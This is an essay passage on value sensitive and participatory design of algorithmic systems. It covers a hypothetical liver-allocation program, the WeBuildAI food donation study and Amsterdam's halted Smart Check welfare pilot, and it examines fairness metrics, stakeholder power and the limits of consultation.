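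An empirical investigation tests these ideas against what people say and do. One technique is to vary a single detail of a question. Researchers studying public records asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then by city, then by home address. The hospital could ask whether a patient should get priority for being five years younger than another, then 20, then 40. The answers would show roughly where people think age begins to matter.

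A technical investigation examines how the technology itself supports or obstructs a value. Here the developers would find that the benefit score does not count anything after the fifth year. They would then return to the conceptual question of what "benefit" means before going back to the patients with a better question.

Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, connects values to software through a hierarchy that van de Poel developed. Designers translate each value into norms, and each norm into design requirements:

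| Level | Working down from a value | Working up from the existing program |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Unclear |
| Norm | Age alone should not decide who gets a liver | Years after the fifth do not count |
| Design requirement | Report offers by age group every three months | Forecast survival over five years |

Working upwards is useful because it reveals norms that nobody chose deliberately. Few stakeholders would accept "years after the fifth do not count" if asked directly. But people could translate the same value into different norms, and Umbrello admits that value sensitive design doesn't provide a clear way of embedding values in a design.

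The solution may lie entirely outside the software. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to consider technology and social structure together. In one project for a large software company, researchers adjusted both the features of a shared code library and the company's policy on using it. The hospital could keep its formula and let younger patients appeal against their ranking.

### Value dams and flows

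When stakeholders want different features, designers can choose between them using a method called value dams and flows. They remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam), then pursue the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have set the threshold for a dam at about 7% to 10% of stakeholders, but they call the right figure an open question.

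Suppose the hospital surveys 200 stakeholders about six possible features of its program:

| Feature | Strongly oppose | Like | Survives a 7% threshold | Survives a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can see their own scores | 2% | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeons can override the ranking if they give a reason | 6% | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| The score counts survival over ten years | 8% | 66% | No | Yes |
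| The score counts survival over five years | 9% | 35% | No | Yes |
| Registered organ donors get extra points | 12% | 58% | No | No |
| Former heavy drinkers lose points | 31% | 44% | No | No |

With a threshold of 10%, both time limits would be acceptable and the hospital would pursue the more popular ten-year limit. With a threshold of 7%, it would have to reject both. Because a benefit score has to count survival over some period, the designers would then need to find another limit or give up on benefit as the goal. Both thresholds are within the range that researchers have used, so the result depends on which one the designers choose.

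Whom the hospital surveys can matter just as much. Suppose the 16 people who strongly oppose the ten-year limit are all older patients. If the hospital also surveyed 100 members of the public and none of them strongly opposed it, the share would fall from 8% to 5.3%. That is below the 7% threshold, so the limit would no longer be ruled out, even though no patient had changed their mind.

The advantage over a majority vote is that a few people with a serious complaint can stop something that most people mildly like. More than half of those surveyed like giving donors extra points, but the 12% who strongly oppose the idea block it. They might include people who can't register because of their religion or medical history. But like averaging, the method rewards people for exaggerating their opposition.

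### Security for pacemakers

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, applied the method to wireless heart implants. Strangers shouldn't be able to change an implant's settings, but emergency staff at an unfamiliar hospital may need to do so quickly. The researchers interviewed patients from a Boston clinic and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. They reported on 13 patients, 11 of whom gave usable ratings:

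| Mock-up | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| A device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 27% | 0% |
| An implant that detects an emergency and allows access | 27% | 18% |
| A wristband that also calls for help in an emergency | 45% | 27% |
| A tattooed password visible only under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% |
| A bracelet engraved with a password | 0% | 27% |
| A basic wristband | 0% | 36% |
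| A wristband with extra functions the patient chooses | 0% | 36% |
| A visible tattooed password | 9% | 55% |

Only one system had no opponents, and fewer than a third of the patients liked it. More than a quarter disliked the most popular system, the emergency wristband. The researchers therefore adapted the method and looked for a set of systems that would suit different patients. Offering the hand-held device, the emergency wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo would give nine of the 11 patients something they liked, while the other two liked none of the eight systems.

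In the interviews, patients also raised objections that a purely technical comparison would have missed. Other security experts had often suggested tattooed passwords to the researchers, but the idea immediately reminded one Jewish patient of concentration camps. Other patients didn't want to wear something that reminded them of their illness or announced it to strangers.

With so few participants, each person counts for 9%, so the percentages are weak evidence about patients in general. The researchers also asked what people disliked, and people can dislike something without strongly opposing it. With a set of options, emergency staff may also lose time if they have to deal with several systems. *CPS* (Denning, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) later studied medical professionals instead of patients, which is the kind of repetition that value sensitive design calls for.

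Patients can wear different bracelets, but the hospital couldn't copy this solution because only one patient can be first in line for a given liver. The study is better evidence that the method can uncover values than that it can settle conflicts over scarce resources.

### Designing for value change

A survey records what people value when they answer it. Van de Poel proposed ways to prepare for later changes in *Design for value change* (2018), which observed that value sensitive design had paid little attention to them. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, develop the proposal. They recommend trying to anticipate changes, monitoring values throughout a technology's life, and giving the technology three features that make later changes easier to handle:

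| Design strategy | What it means | Possible feature of the organ-ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | People can change the system itself | A replaceable fairness metric and a fixed date for reviewing the policy |
| Flexibility in use | People can use the same system in different ways | Overrides for surgeons and a right for patients to contest their ranking |
| Value robustness | The system still works acceptably if values change | A policy that does reasonably well on several conceptions of fairness |

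Developers could make the metric replaceable by keeping the fairness check separate from the survival forecast, so the hospital could change one without rebuilding the other. The hospital would also need to keep its old data. After the race term was removed, many Black patients couldn't recover lost waiting time because the laboratory records they needed were missing.

A review date works best if the policy expires unless the committee renews it. Without an expiry date, an old formula usually stays in use while its review is delayed. The hospital would need a temporary replacement if the policy expired, and a busy committee might still renew the policy without looking at it closely.

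A right to contest helps individual patients without any change to the software. Appeals can also show when the software needs to change. If 30 of the 40 patients who won their appeals last year were under 40, the problem is probably in the formula itself.

Value robustness is harder to pin down. Van Der Weij and colleagues want designs that are "good enough" under different sets of values, and suggest picking the option with the best average across those sets. These can be different options. Here are three policies with invented scores out of ten:

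| Policy | Most benefit within five years | A chance to grow old | Sickest first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count five years | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Count a whole lifetime | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Count ten years and reserve some livers for the sickest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Counting a whole lifetime has the best average but would be a terrible choice if society came to favour the sickest. The mixed policy has a slightly lower average but is always tolerable. A hospital that can easily change its policy might accept the risk to get the higher average, while one that expects to be stuck with its choice for years has more reason to prefer the mixed policy.

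Robustness in the ordinary engineering sense can even make a technology harder to adapt. Van Der Weij and colleagues point out that designers may make a technology more dependable by limiting how people can change or use it. For example, locking a formula protects it from tampering but makes it harder to correct.

### Keeping a learning system correctable

Machine learning adds a difficulty because a system can change after its designers have finished. A program that keeps learning from surgeons' choices could gradually lose a value its designers built in. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that AI, and machine learning in particular, requires a somewhat modified value sensitive design. One modification is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use. *Value Change Sensitive Design* similarly calls for monitoring values from the first design through maintenance.

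Researchers have already applied parts of the approach to AI. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* applies the three investigations to biased algorithms. Van Der Weij and colleagues cite work by De Wildt and Schweizer, who used simulation to explore how values might change around digital voice assistants. Umbrello studied evidence given to a British parliamentary committee on AI and found that very different stakeholder groups shared some values. These shared values could help the groups start talking, but agreeing on a word like "fairness" does little to settle which liver policy to choose.

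Van de Poel proposes building certain "meta-values" permanently into AI systems. These include transparency, accountability and reversibility, and they limit how a system may change over time. A hospital could, for instance, store each earlier version of its liver allocation program so that it could go back if retraining made the rankings worse. Going back would not undo the allocations already made using the newer version.

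Van de Poel deliberately leaves fairness out of the meta-values, arguing that what counts as fair depends on context and may change, so people should be able to revise it. This helps to avoid value lock-in, but people who can easily correct a system can also easily make it worse. A prejudiced committee that took over could use the same settings to rank immigrants last. Accountability would expose what the committee had done but might not stop it.

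Van de Poel accepts that leaving people room to intervene can allow misuse, and thinks the right amount of room depends on the case. A chainsaw should have a lock that forces the user to keep both hands on it, because the gain in safety is worth the lost freedom. For the hospital, a reasonable compromise would be to make weights easy to change and basic legal rights very hard to change, although this means treating at least part of today's idea of fairness as fixed.

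### Ranking values without an ethical theory

Critics of value sensitive design complain that it lacks a proper basis in moral theory. Designers can use it to learn that stakeholders want both equality and more years of life, but it has no rule for which should come first. The University of Washington's *Glossary* of terms in the field lists several ways to handle a value conflict, including weighing costs against benefits, finding a design that removes the conflict, and agreeing to leave it unresolved. Designers have to choose among these approaches, which could lead to different results.

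The lack of a theory is a serious problem for value dams, because the method counts objections with no test of whether they are justified. Suppose 10% of the hospital's stakeholders strongly oppose giving immigrants equal priority. With a threshold of 7%, the method would rule out equal priority, just as it would rule out a policy that humiliated disabled patients.

Defenders can reply that value sensitive design was never meant to count every wish equally. Friedman and colleagues define values with a focus on ethics and morality, and they advise designers to state at the start which values a project supports. The hospital could declare equal consideration for immigrants to be one of these values and leave it out of the survey. It could also combine the method with a moral theory, such as contractualism, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy.

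This answers the objection about prejudice, but only because someone has made a moral judgment before the survey begins. The method helps people apply such judgments and notice their effects, but doesn't replace them.

### Who chooses, and who has power

Designers usually make that judgment, and they also decide which groups to consult, what to ask them and where to set the threshold. In response, Friedman and colleagues ask designers to be open about their own values and their choice of stakeholders. In a project about the Rwandan genocide tribunal, for example, the researchers described their professions, experience in the region and independence from the government.

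Such openness makes designers' choices easier to criticise, but it doesn't let anyone else make them. If the hospital's designers explained that they had left out patients no doctor had referred, those patients would still have no say.

Researchers in the field acknowledge much of this. In 2016, 41 of them met for a week in Leiden and drew up eight "grand challenges": accounting for power, evaluating the method, framing and prioritising values, adoption by industry, technology policy, emotions, intelligent algorithms, and value tensions. They conceded that value sensitive design had not directly addressed power. Many projects had assumed that the research team, an organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing.

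The long wait for agreed changes to the British liver scheme shows why that assumption matters, since more interviews about patients' values wouldn't have ended it. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* offers some guidance on taking power into account. Designers could at least identify who can block a change and what would make them act. For example, a binding expiry date is much stronger than a review that managers can ignore.

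The reply to the claim about AI depends on the whole arrangement adapting, including its institutions. If the institutions fail to adapt, defenders can't dismiss that as a fault in institutions and not in the design method.

### Whether the method works

In the early years of value sensitive design, researchers mostly had to show that designers could take account of values at all. They offered finished projects as evidence, such as a browser tool that gave people more control over cookies. Participants in the Leiden workshop asked for more demanding tests, including whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. They also suggested collecting failed projects as well as successful ones, since a record of successes alone can't show how often the method fails.

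Friedman and colleagues take "progress, not perfection" as a motto, and it would be unfair to expect a design method to end disagreements that philosophers can't. But showing progress requires a comparison. Several hospitals could introduce ranking programs at different times, some with ordinary consultation and others with value sensitive design, along with a separate metric and an expiry date. Researchers could measure how long each hospital took to discover an unfair rule, how long it took to change the rule, and whether the patients who had complained thought the change was an improvement.

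## Participatory design as a reply

Participatory design holds that people affected by a technology should share in the decisions about it. By contrast, a hospital can use value sensitive design to learn what its patients value and still leave every decision to its designers. Sharing decisions gives supporters of participatory design another answer to the claim that AI can't keep up with changing ideas of fairness. The people who live with a system's decisions can report when its standard of fairness no longer fits, and help change it.

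### From Scandinavian workplaces to AI

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that employers would use computers to replace skilled workers or leave them with only routine tasks. As Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues recount in *Participatory AI* (2025), unions and researchers set up joint projects in which workers influenced how automation entered their workplaces. These projects required designers to learn how people did their jobs and workers to learn what the technology could do.

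According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), American companies adopted participatory methods in the 1970s and 1980s mainly to get better products faster and at lower cost. The office workers they involved might get software that was easier to use, but no more control over their jobs.

So "participation" can mean very different amounts of power:

| Degree of participation | What liver patients might do | Who has the final word |
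|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Rank three policies that the hospital has drafted | The hospital |
| Designing together | Draft policies with the developers and try them on past cases | Usually the hospital |
| Holding power | Choose the policy, or refuse to let the hospital use a program at all | The patients |

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar four-step scale, from consulting stakeholders to letting them own the project. Both scales resemble the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Arnstein warned that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim that they considered every side, while only some benefit.

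Delgado and colleagues don't say that every project should hand ownership to stakeholders. If current patients had the final word on liver allocation, for example, they might neglect people who will need a liver in ten years.

### What affected people can notice

A surgeon who has used a ranking for years may no longer notice anything wrong with it, but a patient who is repeatedly passed over has good reason to notice. If patients can get the formula changed, the hospital can adapt even though its program understands nothing about fairness.

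Patients often need more than their own experience to do this. A 30-year-old knows she has waited a long time for a liver, but not that the benefit score ignores everything after the fifth year. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) concerns one remedy, collecting individuals' reports about a system once it is in use. If forty young patients reported unusually long waits, someone could look for a common cause. The reports will still leave out patients who are too ill to send one, and people who benefit from an unfair rule have little reason to complain about it.

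### How WeBuildAI works

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) lets stakeholders build parts of an algorithm themselves, rather than only complain about it. The researchers developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

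The stakeholders' interests conflict. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods then get less food. The researchers spent a year working through this process with them:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that stakeholders had said were important, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation.
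2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and decided which one should get a donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand and test it on a few more pairs. Thirteen of them went on to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons, which the program used to update their learned models.
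4. Participants who had made both kinds of model saw them as graphs, along with cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that better represented their views.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.
6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and how each stakeholder group ranked them, then makes the final choice.

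Ten of the 15 participants who chose between two models preferred the learned one. One man chose his handwritten rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. Dividing each group's share evenly among its members gives these figures:

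| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One staff member's model counted about five times as much as a food pantry's. Nearly everyone wanted the staff to have the most votes because they knew the whole operation. But this also gave almost half the vote to the people whose habits the algorithm was supposed to correct.

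Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on five months of past donations, 1,760 in all:

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | WeBuildAI's top choices |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of organisations that got the least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
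| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but the test included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare it with an algorithm that experts had designed alone. The dispatchers' pattern came from habit rather than deliberate policy, so a formula designed without participation might also have improved on it. The interviews are more direct evidence of what participation achieved. Participants said that the process made the algorithm seem fairer, and about a third came to see the organisation more favourably. However, they were volunteers and may have been well disposed to begin with.

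### What participants changed their minds about

Building the models changed some of the views they were supposed to record. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. He also doubted at first that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions, but ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly".

The rule one staff member wrote herself favoured poor areas, while the model trained on her comparisons gave weight to practical matters such as travel time. She kept the trained model because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while comparing cases reminds them of everyday constraints. If so, developers can influence what stakeholders appear to value by choosing how to ask.

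Staff also learned that they disagreed about whether larger organisations should come first. One had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but saw that many did not and realised she might have been hearing mainly from those who complained. One volunteer trusted the organisation less afterwards because its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

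### Smart Check and its bias tests

Amsterdam's welfare department faced a sharper conflict, because many of the people it consulted didn't want the AI program at all. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

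In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program that would choose which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the program could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 data points. *Researchworthiness*, the program's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists information about applicants' homes, earlier benefits, income and assets as inputs. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that shows how each factor affects the score. Employees would check every flagged application, and a person would make the final decision.

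Officials measured fairness by whether wrongful investigations fell equally on different groups. The first model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a program. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

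The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. They reduced the weight of non-Western applicants whose applications had contained significant errors, and increased the weight of comparable Western applicants. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

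Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought this kind of correction could never be enough. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The Participation Council's objections

The city had presented Smart Check to its Participation Council in late 2021. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including people on benefits and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

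openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's own account, lists three concerns. The council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It also considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables. This addressed part of the discrimination complaint, but the council had asked the city to end the experiment rather than improve it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Elected city councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot.

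The Participation Council could therefore influence how the program worked but not whether the city used it. The council's idea of fairness was also broader than the metric. Even if Smart Check had spread wrongful investigations evenly, the council would still have thought that it subjected every applicant to unjustified suspicion.

### Two accounts of the pilot

From April 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while employees reviewed the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, the program flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny. The bias had also reversed, and the program now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. In their own analysis, the journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city hadn't checked.

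The city gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and that false positives fell, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because a gap found in a pilot of this size could be due to chance. Suppose the program wrongly flagged 45 women and 35 men out of equal numbers of applicants. Even an unbiased program would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The city could therefore see signs of bias without being able to say whether the program discriminated.

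The accounts of performance are harder to reconcile. The journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants, and they published their methods. The city's summary gives no figures, so on this point the journalists' account is more convincing. The Algorithm Register entry doesn't help, because it still describes the pilot's outcome as undecided and repeats the city's earlier claim that Smart Check treated most groups more equally than the existing process.

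In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping it. The project's manager wanted another year to improve the program, but city councillors agreed with the alderman the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

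### Whether stopping resolved the conflict

The city called participation "crucial". It says the Participation Council helped to improve the program and that the politicians who ended it shared the council's concerns. This account is partly true, because the city set a condition, tested whether it could meet it, and stopped the program when it couldn't, before it had affected many people.

But the city made the decision 20 months after the council had asked for it, and mostly because of the pilot's results. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objections about privacy and suspicion would have been just as strong.

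Stopping Smart Check also left applicants with the caseworkers, whose mistakes had more often affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called stopping "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, excessive paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Stopping Smart Check worked as a safety measure, but it settled only the two sides' disagreement about the program. To settle their wider disagreement, the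 city would have had to ask claimants which problem to solve before it chose a tool.

### Token involvement

Critics of participatory AI think many projects give participants even less influence than the Participation Council had. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the appearance of participation to make their decisions look legitimate. The paper distinguishes participation as justice from participation as work or consultation. In participation as justice, according to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), communities help decide whether a model should exist as well as how to build it.

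Delgado and colleagues found little of that in the 80 research projects they reviewed:

| What stakeholders could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help determine the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model itself, such as its features or objective | 8 |
| Reject AI as a solution | 0 |

They found zero partly because of how they chose the projects. They looked for papers describing the design of an AI system, so a community that refused such a system would probably not appear.

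A more recent review, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), seems more encouraging. It mapped 131 participatory projects and classified 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. But it included only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, so it can't show that token involvement has become rarer. Participation was also much less common in model development (nine projects) and training (16) than in defining the problem (85).

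Some practitioners defend limited involvement. One developer told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time, but that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it replaces stronger participation. In Amsterdam, consultation improved the model by getting age removed from it, but it also let the city describe a project that claimants had opposed as successful participation. Organisers can make such descriptions harder to defend by stating in advance which decisions are open and whether participants can say no.

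### Unpaid work and the power to refuse

Many people contribute to AI without anyone asking them. Sloane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition. It relied on photographs people had posted online and labels from online workers. People also help train AI when they solve a puzzle to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask contributors for consent, let them opt out, and pay them.

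WeBuildAI paid its participants $10 an hour, so this criticism is partly about budgets. But payment doesn't give people a say in what happens to their work. Birhane and colleagues describe a group of more than 400 people who built translation tools for African languages by sharing data and decisions openly. This openness meant companies could profit from the work without giving much back.

In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to give companies the data and insisted that any technology built with it directly benefit Māori people. They could refuse because they controlled something the companies needed. Amsterdam's welfare applicants had no such power, since anyone who withheld personal data would have had trouble getting benefits.

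### Who takes part

Birhane and colleagues point out that the people left out of participation are typically the worst off, including those with little time, low literacy or few connections. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. One developer's approach was "just talk to some of your friends". In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined 37 projects and found that researchers mostly recruited people who would use the system or label its data. Ajmani and colleagues add that people with a looser connection to AI, such as those whose data trained it, often lack the information they need even to give meaningful consent.

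WeBuildAI has the same weakness. All but one of its participants were white, and none was a client of the food pantries. Lee and colleagues explain that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the clients, who usually didn't know how the food reached them, so pantry staff spoke for them. Dong and colleagues' surveys of welfare claimants show how easily such stand-ins can be wrong.

Organisers can reduce the problem with targeted recruitment, flexible hours and online sessions. How much it matters depends on what participants are there to do. A single pantry client, typical or not, could reveal that deliveries arrive after the last bus home. But if participants are deciding how to divide food between neighbourhoods, people in unrepresented neighbourhoods have good reason to object.

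Birhane and colleagues therefore argue that participation can't replace democratic politics, especially where a government uses coercion. Investigating welfare applicants is a clear example. Even if the Participation Council had welcomed Smart Check, elected councillors should have debated it before officials tried it on real applicants.

### Consultation that happens only once

The criticism of participatory design most relevant to changing ideas of fairness is that participation usually ends too soon. In the review by Delgado and colleagues, 68 projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to learn people's preferences or values, and 57 of them did so only once. A single consultation can't capture views that participants form later.

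Asking people to train models that vote for them doesn't avoid this. A developer of a system for allocating resources told Delgado and colleagues that participants' priorities changed so much during the process that it was like "trying to hit a moving target". Once finished, the models stay as they are. If the WeBuildAI volunteer decided a year later that size mattered after all, his model would keep voting as if it didn't. Lee and colleagues considered letting people join or update their models at any time, but in 2019 they were still only planning to use the algorithm in the field.

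*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes turning people's concerns into tests that developers run on every new version of a system. For example, the Participation Council's objection to using age could become a test that two applicants who differ only in age get the same risk score. If a later version failed, developers would know without holding another meeting.

This would stop developers from quietly undoing what participants had won. But a test records what people cared about when they proposed it, so it can't detect a new concern, and an old test could block a change that people now want. Participants would need to meet regularly to add and retire tests. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns, however, that repeated consultation without tangible results can lead to "participation fatigue".

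### Evidence from systems in use

There is reasonable evidence that participation can change a design, since it determined the weights in WeBuildAI and led to the removal of variables from Smart Check. There is much less evidence that it changes systems already in use, and the reply about adaptation depends on such changes.

Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers who had worked on participatory projects. They found that working conditions limited how far the researchers could involve people, and that a project's results depended on the relationships the researchers built with participants. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own networks, but some of the developers who spoke to Delgado and colleagues also described short timelines and uncertain funding, which would make it hard to keep involving people after launch. Mushkani lists 79 of the 131 mapped projects as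 active, but only 29 records give an end date, so the collection provides little evidence of how long projects last. It also doesn't rate how much influence participants had.

Other recent work is at an earlier stage. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups jointly mapped a system that a city uses to apply its policies. The map could show outsiders where to direct a complaint, although the ombudsmen and groups were again speaking for other citizens. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), stakeholders can contribute components to a larger AI system. The paper suggests that these components could vote as the models in WeBuildAI do. So far, the researchers have assembled and run the systems themselves.

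Amsterdam's pilot also shows what participants would need to keep a live system fair. No single applicant could have discovered that the bias had reversed, because that took a comparison across nearly 1,600 applications. Claimants could have asked about applicants with children, which the city didn't do, but they would have needed the city's data to find the answer. A participation council meant to notice unfairness after launch therefore needs regular access to the system's results and enough power to make someone act on them.
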